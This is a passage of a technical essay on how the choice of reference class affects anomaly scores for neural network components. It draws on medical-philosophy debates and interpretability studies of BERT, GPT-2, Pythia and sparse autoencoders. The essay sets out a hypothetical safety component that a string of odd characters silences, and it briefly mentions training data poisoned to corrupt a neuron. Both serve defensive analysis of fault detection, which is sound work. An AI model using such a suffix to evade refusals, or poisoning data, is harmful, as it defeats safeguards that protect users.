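They can also disagree about fairness. In a position paper for the International Osteoporosis Foundation, Kanis and co-authors defend separate American versions of FRAX for different racial and ethnic groups, arguing that a single version would unfairly discriminate against Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They also object to fixed density thresholds for the same reason.

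Even someone who only wants accurate predictions has to choose a reference class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* attributes the difficulty to finite data, which give estimates for large enough groups but never an individual's own probability. Different groups can give very different estimates for the same person.

A purpose therefore rules out some classes but leaves several, and a researcher should explain how they chose among those. In *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022) recommend a short document that does this for software. Their example is an app that warns people about their snoring, which needs some idea of healthy snoring. The developers would write down how they understand health, how this shaped the app and why they think it was reasonable. Readers could then see the reasons even if they disagreed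 with them. An anomaly score could come with a similar note about R.

### Prediction and malfunction

A class chosen because it predicts well may no longer show that anything is wrong with the part. Schwartz makes this objection to conditions defined by risk, which he thinks are not diseases because they involve no dysfunction. Binney replies that bone density is only a rough guide to bone strength, and that fracture risk may be a more accurate measure of how well a bone does its job.

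This works for some of the factors in FRAX but not for all. Smokers break bones more often than comparable non-smokers, but they also die earlier, which leaves them less time to break a hip. Once FRAX allows for this, smoking becomes only a weak risk factor, even though the smoker's bones are no stronger. FRAX also has separate versions for different countries, so two people with identical bones and habits can have different risks in Britain and Argentina, and both estimates may be accurate.

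A network component can be merely a warning sign in the same way. Suppose models with a weak negation head often misread medical notes. The head may cause the errors, or poor training data may have produced both the weak head and some other fault that causes them. A researcher can test this by raising the head's contribution from 0.40 to 0.60 and running the same notes again. If the model makes fewer errors, the weak head probably caused some of them, and it makes sense to say it works badly for this purpose. If nothing changes, other components may have been compensating for the head, or it may only have been a sign of a fault elsewhere.

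## Training inputs as the class

A researcher can build a reference class from a single network by running it on its training inputs and recording how the component responds to each one. In the grid of networks and inputs, this class is the rest of the component's row.

The main argument for using the training inputs as the reference class is that training shaped the component on these inputs, so its usual responses to them are the ones training left in place. Training had little chance to correct a response that rarely occurs on the training data. The responses have to be recorded from the finished model, because the component responded differently to the same inputs early in training.

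Training inputs are plentiful. If a neuron is active on 0.01% of inputs, a million inputs will contain about 100 activations, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 10%. Running a model on a million inputs takes far less compute than retraining it 20 times, and it doesn't require matching neurons across networks.

Using the training inputs as the reference class has the same drawback for neurons that Jeong's baseline test has for whole models. A neuron that training left silent on every input looks perfectly typical when compared with its own activations on those inputs.

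### Corpus, conversations and live traffic

Developers usually train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on a smaller set of conversations and tasks, which turns it into an assistant. After release, it receives live traffic, the inputs that users send.

The pretraining corpus is the largest of these, but often only the developer has it. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) chose the Pythia family of language models for *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* partly because its pretraining corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it. An outsider who studies a commercial model has to substitute other text, which changes the reference class.

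Post-training data influenced the weights last, and it can differ a lot from the pretraining corpus. For example, chat models use a special marker to open each user's turn. A component that detects this marker would be active in every conversation but almost never on pretraining text. It would look abnormal compared with the corpus, even though it is doing what post-training trained it to do.

The main advantage of training data is that the model learned from it, which is not true of live traffic. Live traffic can still give a useful warning when today's activity is unusual for a particular service, but it is a risky standard for whether a component works properly. Hausman describes the same problem in medicine, where scurvy is statistically normal in a place where nobody gets vitamin C. He therefore judges health by "benchmark" environments, which are widespread, stable and long-lasting.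 Suppose a company's scanner garbles every page before the model reads it, and a component that normally recognizes dates fails on nearly all of them. The component is failing even though this behavior is typical of that company's traffic.

The training corpus is a model's closest equivalent to a benchmark environment. The match is loose because a corpus also contains garbled pages and topics too rare for the model to have learned to handle.

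### A neuron that fires on code

Even after choosing the corpus, a researcher has to decide whether to use all of it. Suppose that computer code makes up 1% of a corpus, and that a neuron fires strongly on 50% of code and on 0.01% of everything else. Its overall firing rate is

0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.51%

Suppose also that the researcher flags a firing as anomalous if the neuron fires on fewer than 1% of the inputs in the class. The neuron fires on a short program. This is anomalous relative to the whole corpus but normal relative to other code, on which the neuron fires about half the time. The anomaly score gives the same two results if a firing counts as 1 and silence as 0. The table adds two other classes, including the live traffic of a hypothetical coding assistant whose inputs are 60% code.

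| Reference class | Inputs on which the neuron fires | Anomaly score of a firing | Result with a 1% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 0.51% | 14 | flagged |
| Code only | 50% | 1 | passes |
| Everything except code | 0.01% | 100 | flagged |
| Live traffic, 60% code | 30% | 1.5 | passes |

Whether a firing passes when judged against the whole corpus depends on how much of the corpus is code. If the developers had doubled the share of code to 2%, the overall rate would have been 1.01% and the same firing would have passed, with no change to the neuron.

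Using the whole corpus as the reference class also gives a firing on a cake recipe the same score as a firing on a program, although the component fires on a recipe 1 time in 10,000 and on a program half the time. About 98% of the flags would fall on code, where there is nothing to explain, and an engineer checking them would soon stop reading them.

Comparing code only with other code avoids the false alarms, but "code" may still be too broad a class. If half of the code is Python, and the neuron fires on all of it and on no other code, then its silence on a Python program would be very strange. But that silence would look normal compared with code in general, because the neuron is silent on half of it.

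### The BERT study

The choice of inputs can also change what a component appears to do. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and it is tiny by current standards.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, taken from four data sets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering test, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron studied in the final layer, the paper examined the ten sentences in a data set that activated the neuron most. This is a common way to guess a neuron's function, and it amounts to picking the inputs with the highest anomaly scores in that data set.

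Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about what a song means. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Its top sentences from the novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Someone who had seen the results from only one dataset could have described the neuron confidently, but the other two would have refuted that description. BERT's developers had trained it on both Wikipedia and the same collection of novels, so using only training inputs would not have resolved the conflict.

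Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from the 25 neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. The neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns each across the data sets.

Part of the explanation is that the four data sets occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, and sentences close together in this space tend to be similar. The top ten sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a theme, whether or not the direction represents that theme. Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did. The annotators probably contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

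The level of activity that counted as high also differed between data sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of a neuron's ten highest activations in one data set with the range in another, and the two overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, every value in one top ten was lower than every value in the other, so an activation that was extreme among Quora questions might be much less unusual among sentences from novels.

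In each of the four data sets, between 23% and 30% of the pairings of a common word with a neuron showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% did so in all four, but chance would produce almost none, so BERT does seem to represent some things in the same way across very different texts. A researcher who wants to know what a neuron does in general should look for associations that hold across data sets, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets.

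Latents from a sparse autoencoder are meant to respond to one thing each, so they may be less prone to this illusion. But the autoencoder learns its latents from a corpus, and the choice of corpus affects which latents exist. A latent that helps to describe half of all code is useful on 0.5% of inputs if code is 1% of the corpus, and on 25% if code is half of it. Training on the second corpus therefore rewards the latent fifty times as often. An autoencoder trained on the first may leave the latent out, or merge it with something more common, before anyone has chosen a class to compare it with.

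### Circuits found on rare and common words

Researchers who search for circuits also have to choose inputs for the search. Makou and colleagues tested whether this choice changes the circuit by varying the words in a task that otherwise stays the same. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the original five again, and the model has to output the target next. The task only requires copying, so the meaning of the words is irrelevant.

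One study sorted words into bands by how often they occur in the Pile and built a separate set of sequences from each of four bands. A fifth set, the control, drew words in proportion to their frequency. The study then searched for the circuit with ACDC, an algorithm that replaces the signal on one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes. It ran three searches for each set in each of five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, which produced 75 circuits.

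The circuits for different word-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare words were systematically larger. But Makou and colleagues found that connections that seemed specialized for one band generally helped on other bands too, so the larger circuits don't necessarily mean that the model has extra machinery for rare words. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. They use the term "phantom specialization" for this mismatch between how much the circuits differ and how much their connections do the same job.

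Repeating the ACDC search with new words from the same frequency band also produced different circuits, probably because a network has several routes to the same result. The algorithm can delete one route if it keeps another, and small differences in the inputs determine which one it keeps. A component that appears only in the rare-word circuit may therefore have the same role for common words.

The tests could detect specialization when it existed. Makou and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task in which one cue called for copying and another for a memorized answer. They checked directly that the two rules used different components, and their method found the difference. It might still miss effects on accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points, as well as specialization at particular word positions or in features inside a component, which they did not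 examine.

Other changes to the input may matter more than word frequency. Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and co-authors on a task in which the model must identify which of two named people received something. Circuits for individual prompts fell into families by wording, and the same attention head could carry different internal signals in different families while keeping its general role. Franco and co-authors did not test whether the circuits were interchangeable, so some of this variety could also be phantom specialization.

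Membership in a discovered circuit is a poor choice of x for a reference class. If a head is in the circuit found on common words but not in the one found on rare words, the search may have left it out by accident. A researcher can check this by testing each circuit on every class of inputs, which takes more work than comparing the two circuit diagrams.

### The inputs behind a replacement value

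Ablation can involve another set of inputs, because it may replace a component's output with zero, with the component's mean over a set of inputs, or with its value on another input (resampling). Makou and colleagues note that this choice can change the measured effects, and therefore the circuit that a search recovers.

For example, suppose the code neuron's activation is 10 when it fires and 0 otherwise, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the model's score for a closing bracket as the next symbol. When the neuron fires on a program, it adds 1.0 to that score. Replacing its activation with zero removes the full 1.0. Replacing it with the neuron's mean over the whole corpus, about 0.05, removes 0.995. Replacing it with the neuron's mean over code, which is 5, removes only 0.5, so the neuron looks half as important.

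The neuron is inactive on the cake recipe, so replacing its activation with zero correctly shows no effect. Replacing it with the mean over code, which is 5, would add 0.5 to the score for a closing bracket, and a careless reader might conclude that the neuron matters for recipes. In this example the neuron also never takes the value 5, so the rest of the network receives a signal that did not occur in training. Resampling avoids this because every replacement is a value the neuron actually takes. If the other inputs are code, half of the replacements will be 10 and half will be 0, so the average loss is again 0.5.

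The narrower replacement is also valid, but it measures something different. Replacing the neuron's output with its mean over code removes only what distinguishes this program from others, while using the mean over the corpus also removes the information that the text is code. To study how the model recognizes code, a researcher should use replacement values from ordinary text. Values from other programs are better for studying how it matches brackets.

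Makou and colleagues chose the narrower class for their copying task. They took their replacement signals from a sequence in which random words from the same frequency band replaced the repeated ones. Everything else stayed the same, so the damage reflected the loss of the repetition. If they had replaced rare words with common ones, the change in frequency might have caused part of the damage.

### Overdoses, poison and sleep

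Kingma and Hausman have debated the medical version of this choice, whether to judge an organ against organs in similar circumstances or against the whole population. *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* (Thorell 2021) traces the main stages of the debate.

In 2010, Kingma pointed out that healthy organs do different things at different times. Carol's digestive system, for example, works at full capacity while she relaxes after a meal and is almost dormant when she has fasted or is exercising. Doctors would call it healthy on all three occasions. A statistical theory can allow for this by comparing her digestive system with what is typical in each situation. But if Carol swallows a poison that paralyzes her digestion, her digestive system will also be dormant, and that is typical in that situation too.

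An overdose of paracetamol, a common painkiller, raises the same difficulty, because liver failure is a typical response to it. Thorell adds, in the abstract of a talk, that broken bones are a typical response to violence. If the theory compares only organs in the same situation, all these conditions count as normal. If it ignores the situation, a healthy stomach counts as defective whenever it has nothing to digest.

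Hausman replied that Kingma had conflated two questions, because losing liver function is typical after an overdose but still not normal. Hausman compares organs' capacities across the whole reference class. Carol's empty stomach is healthy because it could still digest a meal, whereas a liver damaged by an overdose can no longer do what most livers can.

Kingma answered that too many conditions would count as diseases under this comparison. A pregnant woman is less able than most people to run, lift things or hold moderate amounts of urine, and part of her immune system is less active, but doctors regard all this as a normal part of pregnancy. Kingma makes the same point about sleep, which nobody considers a disease even though a sleeping person cannot do most of what awake people can do.

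Thorell sides with Hausman. A woman who is not pregnant would have the same difficulties if she were, so she and a pregnant woman have the same capacities and differ only in their situation. On this view, a situation includes conditions inside the body, such as a fetus or a hormone level. The same argument works for sleep, since anyone would be unresponsive when asleep.

But the reply makes the poison harder to explain. Poison in the stomach is also inside the body, and anyone who swallowed it would stop digesting. If the poison wears off by evening and Carol's digestion recovers, her case looks very much like sleep. Thorell's account works well for a liver that stays damaged after the drug has gone, but less well for harm that lasts only as long as its cause. A defender also can't rely on poisonings being rare. *Health and environment from adaptation to adaptivity* points out that humans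 evolved alongside the malaria parasite, which makes it part of their normal environment.

### All inputs or inputs like this one

Using the whole training corpus as the reference class corresponds to Hausman's use of the whole population, and using only inputs similar to the current one corresponds to Kingma's use of similar circumstances. The code neuron is active on code and inactive elsewhere, much as a stomach is active after meals, so its normal activity on code looks like a fault when judged against the whole corpus.

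An invented safety component shows what goes wrong with the second. Suppose the component fires on 99.5% of harmful requests, which leads the model to refuse them, and on almost nothing else. Harmful requests make up 0.1% of all inputs. Somebody discovers that adding a certain string of odd characters to a request keeps the component silent 97% of the time. The component is now silent on a harmful request that contains the string, and the researcher flags any silence that occurs on fewer than 1% of the class:

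- Among harmful requests with the string, 97% produce silence, so this one passes.
- Among all harmful requests, about 0.5% produce silence, so the researcher flags it.
- Among all inputs, about 99.9% produce silence, so it passes again.

The string that triggers the component's failure is like the paracetamol overdose in Kingma's example. If the reference class includes only inputs containing the string, the failure is typical and so counts as normal, as Kingma would predict. It also counts as normal if the class includes all training inputs, because the component usually has nothing to do and inactivity is therefore typical. Only the intermediate class, the inputs that give the component something to do, makes the failure count as abnormal.

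Hausman's appeal to capacities is hard to apply to network components. A released model's weights normally stay fixed while it processes input, so no input can do lasting damage to a component, as an overdose can to a liver. The component has the same capacities before, during and after the harmful request. To judge those capacities, a researcher would need to compare them with those of other networks or with a standard of good performance.

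Thorell proposes a standard of the second kind for organs. An organ's score is the life expectancy an exemplary organism would have with that organ's whole pattern of responses, divided by the organism's original life expectancy. For example, if the bone marrow of a 60-year-old with untreated leukemia would cut the exemplary organism's remaining life expectancy from 20 years to 0.2, the marrow scores 0.01. For networks, one might transplant a component's responses into a good network and measure how much errors rise, but this loses the convenience of working with one model.

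Another solution uses a single model and looks directly for an intermediate reference class. In *Functions and their Appropriate Rate of Performance*, Garson and Piccinini (2011) revised Boorse's theory in response to Kingma. They judge a part in the typical situations where it contributes to survival or reproduction, and call it dysfunctional if it cannot work there at an adequate rate. For the safety component, those situations are harmful requests, if someone has made refusing them the goal. For the code neuron, they are probably programs with brackets to close.

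The proposal picks out the useful class in both examples, but only if the description of the situation is fairly coarse. Digestion contributes to survival after a meal, but not after a meal with poison in it. Likewise, the safety component contributes on harmful requests, but hardly ever on those with the string. Someone still has to decide that the string alters a request without making it a new kind of request.

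Werkhoven's rule that a suspected defect cannot define the class supports that decision, if the rule also covers suspected causes. The researcher suspects that the string disables the component, so the string cannot define the class. Nobody suspects that code harms the code neuron, so it is fair to compare programs with other programs. That would change if the developers came to believe that someone had planted faulty programs in the training data to corrupt the neuron. Its response to code would then be in doubt. Every record of that response comes from the same, possibly corrupted network, so the developers would have to look at other networks.

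## Other training runs as the class

Comparing a network with others can reveal some faults that its own records don't show. If a component went wrong through bad luck during training, most other runs won't have the same fault. The closest comparison is with runs that use the same training recipe and differ only in seed. These runs share an architecture, data and an objective, much as members of a species share a body plan. They also share any fault in the data, so they are of little use for detecting the effects of deliberately planted training examples.

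The seed class also avoids one of the difficulties Kingma raises. Her XST works because gay men have something in common that might matter to a theory of health. Seeds are arbitrary numbers, and runs with odd seeds have nothing in common that runs with even seeds lack. So nobody has a reason to propose a rival theory that divides runs by seed, although the finished networks may still fall into clusters.

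*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that nearly fits this class. Its "learning condition" consists of the data distribution, the number of training examples, the class of models, the objective and the training procedure. Repeated training under one condition gives a probability distribution of networks, and the definition also lets the sample of training examples vary. Two independent runs agree reliably at the 95% level if they have at least a 95% chance of passing a chosen test of agreement.

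Choosing the seed class leaves open what the runs should have in common, and whether two runs agree can depend on the test. Suppose two networks represent the same inputs, but one stretches the distances between the inputs unevenly without changing the order of those distances. Every input keeps the same nearest neighbors, so the networks agree on a test that compares neighbors, but they may disagree on a test that compares distances.

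### Finding the same neuron in another run

Neuron 347 in one training run has no special relation to neuron 347 in another, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. So a researcher has to match neurons across runs by what they do.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this by comparing activity. They used copies of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which a Stanford project had trained from scratch with five different seeds. Their score for a neuron in one run takes five steps:

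1. Run all five networks on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and record every neuron's activation on each token.
2. Calculate the correlation between the chosen neuron and every neuron in another run, and keep the highest. A correlation of 1 means that two activations rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.
3. Replace the neurons in each layer of the other run with random mixtures of them, roughly a rotation of the layer's axes, and find the highest correlation again.
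4. Subtract the highest correlation with a mixture from the highest correlation with a real neuron.
5. Do the same for the remaining three runs and average the four differences.

The result is the neuron's excess correlation. The mixtures are needed because GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so many that some neuron will correlate with almost anything. They also test whether single neurons are the right thing to compare, since a mixture that matches equally well would suggest they are not.

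In an invented example, a neuron's best matches in the four other runs have correlations of 0.82, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76, which average 0.79. The best mixtures average 0.22, so the excess correlation is 0.57. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they admit that no principled threshold exists.

These scores depend on the inputs, so a reference class of networks must also specify a class of inputs. Suppose a neuron in one run fires on every computer program and nothing else, while its best match in another run fires on every program and every cake recipe. If programs and recipes each make up 1% of the inputs, the correlation is 0.70. With 10% programs and 1% recipes it is 0.95, and with 1% programs and 10% recipes it is 0.29. The same two neurons could therefore count as a match on one body of text but not on another. Gurnee and colleagues took their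 tokens from the Pile, which is varied but is still only one possible mixture of text.

### How many neurons have a counterpart

Only 1,253 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, passed with an excess above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and was 4.2% in the small GPT-2. A neuron with a close match in one run usually had a similarly close match in the others.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, reanalyzed the five small runs using 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons were universal at the 0.5 threshold. Changing the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubled or halved that share, to 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of runs separately instead of averaging over four, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier 4.2%.

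Even at the loosest of these thresholds, about 89% of neurons have no counterpart in another run. These neurons have no anomaly score, because there are no values to average. On a statistical account, it makes little sense to treat the lack of a counterpart as an anomaly in itself, because most neurons in these networks lack one.

The universal neurons tend to be the ones that people can understand. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, for a comma just before the current token and for medical text. Many had near duplicates in the same network, including 105 neurons that responded to the beginning of a text. For those, the "best match" in another run is one of many similar neurons, and might change if the match were computed on slightly different inputs.

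Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's output substantially, whereas setting all the other neurons to zero hardly changed it. The second result is surprising, because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, and it should be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, the seed class covers a small but important part of the network.

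### Damaged neurons drop out of the class

A worse problem with matching by correlation is that a fault can destroy the match. Suppose a neuron normally fires on 1% of inputs, but in one run it fires on only a fifth of those inputs. Its correlation with a healthy counterpart is about 0.45. If the best mixture has a correlation of 0.20, the excess is only 0.25, and the researcher concludes that the neuron has no counterpart instead of flagging it as damaged. Mr. Smith's heart doesn't pose this problem, because it can be identified however badly it pumps.

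Some faulty neurons are still matched. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron that responds to all the right inputs at half the usual strength still correlates perfectly with its counterparts. It would be included in the comparison and get a low score.

One remedy is to match neurons on one measure and score them on another, for example by pairing neurons that have the same effect on the output and then comparing when they fire. Gurnee and colleagues studied such output effects separately. They found one neuron that makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050, and others that promote or suppress other groups of tokens.

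A researcher can also count types of neuron instead of matching individual neurons across runs. In all five runs of the medium-sized GPT-2, neurons that promote a group of tokens became more common after the middle layers, and neurons that suppress a group became much more common near the final layer. A new run without this pattern would be unusual for its training recipe. The count could not identify which neurons were responsible, but it would work even if no neuron had a counterpart in another run.

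### Circuits in equally accurate runs

Circuits are easier to match across runs than neurons, because a researcher can identify a circuit in each run by the task it carries out. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the size of such a circuit varies between networks that perform equally well.

They began with 30 tiny recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Each had six hidden units and learned to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. All 30 got every string right.

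He and colleagues used an interchange intervention to find the circuit. They had the network process the first three digits of a string and, separately, three "donor" digits. They then copied the activations of some hidden units from the donor pass into the original pass and had the network process the rest of the string. If the final answer fit the donor digits, the copied units carried the information. They tested every set of units on all 512 combinations of digits, and defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

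Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Compared with the other 29, the network that needed four has an anomaly score of about +2.8, which the usual cut-off of two standard deviations would flag. But it makes no mistakes, and nobody has shown that using an extra unit harms it.

He and colleagues then tested language models on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with the five Stanford runs, this time copying the outputs of attention heads at the last token. They shortlisted 14 heads in each model and tried every combination of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tried each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

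| Model | Success of the best pair of heads | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 46.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |

All six models got between 98.9% and 99.8% of the prompts right. At the 90% threshold, exactly one pair of heads was enough in each seed model, and no pair was enough in GPT-2 small. At 95%, the seed models differed because two of them needed a third head. The figure of four for GPT-2 small holds only among its 14 shortlisted heads.

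Two of the seed models cleared the 90% threshold by less than one percentage point, as did the best set of three heads in GPT-2 small. Raising the threshold to 91% would have changed the circuit size of all three. Results this close to the threshold also take more interventions to confirm. He and colleagues needed a median of about 44,000 and 73,000 to confirm that two heads were enough in the two borderline seed models, but fewer than 700 in each of the others. The usual shortcut is to test the candidates on a batch of prompts and check whether any clears the threshold. With 100 prompts, this gave the wrong answer 38% of the time when the best set actually fell half a percentage point short.

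### Whether GPT-2 small is anomalous

Circuit size at the 90% threshold gives no anomaly score for GPT-2 small, because all five seed models need two heads and the formula would divide by a standard deviation of zero. At 95%, the seed models average 2.4 heads with a standard deviation of 0.55, and GPT-2 small scores +2.9. The success of the best pair is a better choice of x because it doesn't jump at a threshold. The seed models average 94.1% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so GPT-2 small, at 46.6%, scores about −14.5.

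That is a very large difference, but GPT-2 small isn't a member of the class. OpenAI trained it, while the Stanford runs use a different recipe that, among other things, scales the attention calculation differently from layer to layer. The comparison therefore varies the recipe as well as the seed. Learning whether three heads is unusual for OpenAI's recipe would require training more models with that recipe.

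The locations of the heads also suggest a difference in design. In every seed model, the successful pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The three heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8, and all belong to a group that earlier researchers identified as inhibiting the repeated name. The seed models share a pattern that GPT-2 small lacks, as expected if the training recipe matters, but one OpenAI model isn't enough to establish that it does.

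A difference of one head is also common among models that nobody considers faulty. He et al. tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of newer language models, on the capitals of countries. The middle-sized model used two heads and the other two used three, and all of them were almost perfectly accurate. GPT-2 small is unusual compared with the Stanford runs, but there is no good reason to call it defective.

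### Changing the seed of the instrument

Latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a further source of variation, because the SAE has its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same network, with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed.

Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, using an algorithm that makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each latent has two directions, one that the SAE uses to detect it and one that it uses to rebuild the activations. They counted a latent as shared if both directions led to the same partner and the similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. On Pythia 160M, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, compared with only 30% of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B.

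Adding more SAEs to the comparison reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of American court cases, so a latent found in only one SAE isn't necessarily meaningless. Some older SAE designs agreed more closely across seeds.

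A comparison of two networks has to allow for differences between SAEs trained on the same network. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on each of two runs and, using some method of matching latents across networks, finds that 40% have counterparts. If two SAEs trained on a single network share only 42% of their latents, nearly all of the mismatch could come from the SAEs, so the 40% figure would be weak evidence that the runs learned different things. The T-score corrects for differences between bone scanners, but no such correction is available here, because a researcher has to train a new SAE on each network.

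In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappears across SAE training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, took one as an anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each of its latents. A latent with matches in 76 of them has a reappearance rate of 0.80. The average rate was about 0.75, but many latents reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

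The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had little effect, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. But the unstable latents weren't just noise, because together they covered much the same region of the network's activations in every SAE. The individual latents differed between SAEs, much as two surveyors can map the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest.

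Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about SAEs. They theorize that a network's representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 70% of the latents in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. This doesn't contradict the lower figures from Paulo and Belrose, because Peng, Kleinberg and Garg varied the SAE's size rather than its seed. Both results are compatible with a large group of latents that appear consistently and another group that changes with the settings.

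None of these three studies compares independently trained networks, but they imply that studies using the seed class should train several SAEs on each run and compare only latents that reappear reliably within a run. A latent that appears in only some of the SAEs trained on the same network can't be evidence that the network is abnormal.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Even a perfectly matched component is hard to judge against a handful of runs. Suppose a researcher has n reference runs and one run under suspicion, all from the same recipe. If nothing is wrong, the suspect run is as likely as any other to have the lowest value, so the chance that it does is 1 in n + 1. That is the smallest p-value a test based on rank alone can give:

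smallest p = 1 / (n + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a value at least as extreme as the suspect run's if that run is an ordinary member of the class. With five reference runs, p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, however extreme the value is. Reaching the conventional 5% level takes at least 19 reference runs, or 39 if the researcher would count unusually high values as well as low ones. Using more prompts doesn't lower the smallest possible p, because it makes each run's value more precise without adding runs.

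The researcher also has to choose which network to test before seeing the results. The recurrent network with four units was the most extreme of 30, which gives p = 1/30, or 0.033. But any set of 30 networks has a most extreme member, so this p-value is meaningful only if the researcher had already singled out that network for another reason.

If GPT-2 small had come from the Stanford recipe, an anomaly score as low as its −14.5 against five runs would have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, after allowing for how roughly five values determine a standard deviation. The rank test would still give 1 in 6. The entire difference comes from assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, which five values can't confirm. The assumption is also doubtful here because success rates near 100% can fall much further than they can rise. The 1 in 10,000 therefore shouldn't be taken literally, though a score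 that extreme is still a good reason to investigate.

Small classes also produce more false alarms. When a researcher estimates the mean and standard deviation from five runs, about 7% of ordinary values score below −2, even if the values follow a normal distribution. A check of 10,000 working components would give about 710 false alarms, instead of the 230 expected if the mean and standard deviation were known exactly.

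Correcting a rank test for thousands of components is impractical because it takes too many reference runs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5% across 10,000 components, the standard correction lowers the p-value threshold for each component to 0.000005, which takes at least 199,999 reference runs to reach. A researcher with 19 runs would do better to choose one component in advance, or to use a single measure for the whole network, such as the number of neurons of a certain type in each layer.

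### Models that someone trained only once

Gurnee et al., Nandan et al. and He et al. all used the same five Stanford runs of GPT-2 small. Their results support one another less than results from three separate samples would, because an oddity in one of those runs would appear in all three papers. If a researcher treats one of the five runs as the suspect, only four are left for comparison, and the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.20. The Stanford project also provides five runs of GPT-2 medium, but those belong to a different reference class.

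Larger sets of runs are feasible for small models. The 30 recurrent networks were all trained for a single paper, and Biderman and colleagues describe a study that used hundreds of small models. Cost is the obstacle for the largest commercial models. If one training run costs $100 million, the 19 others needed for a simple 5% test would cost $1.9 billion. A company that has trained its model only once has no reference runs, so n = 0 and the smallest possible p is 1.

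The company could train many small models with the same data and objective and use them as stand-ins. The findings may not carry over to a larger model, since GPT-2 small had more than three times the share of universal neurons that GPT-2 medium had. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but they tested too few sizes to tell. If it does, the company could match fewer of a large model's neurons across training runs, even if it could pay for those runs.

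When no other run exists at full size, there is no mean or standard deviation from which to compute an anomaly score for the large model's component. Small models trained with the same recipe can still show how much its results depend on chance. If all 20 small runs develop a particular circuit, its absence from the large model deserves an explanation, but the absence is much less notable if only 12 of them develop it.

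## Earlier and related checkpoints as the class

A company that has trained its largest model only once can still compare it with related checkpoints. These are available at little or no extra expense, because developers usually save checkpoints during a run and may fine-tune the final one into several products.

The parts of related checkpoints also correspond almost one to one. Within one run, training changes the weights in small steps, so neuron 347 at one checkpoint is still neuron 347 at the next. Most features survive fine-tuning too. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) examines language models trained further to handle images, and reports that this training typically adapts around 5% of their features. A researcher can therefore find a damaged neuron by its number, even if it works badly.

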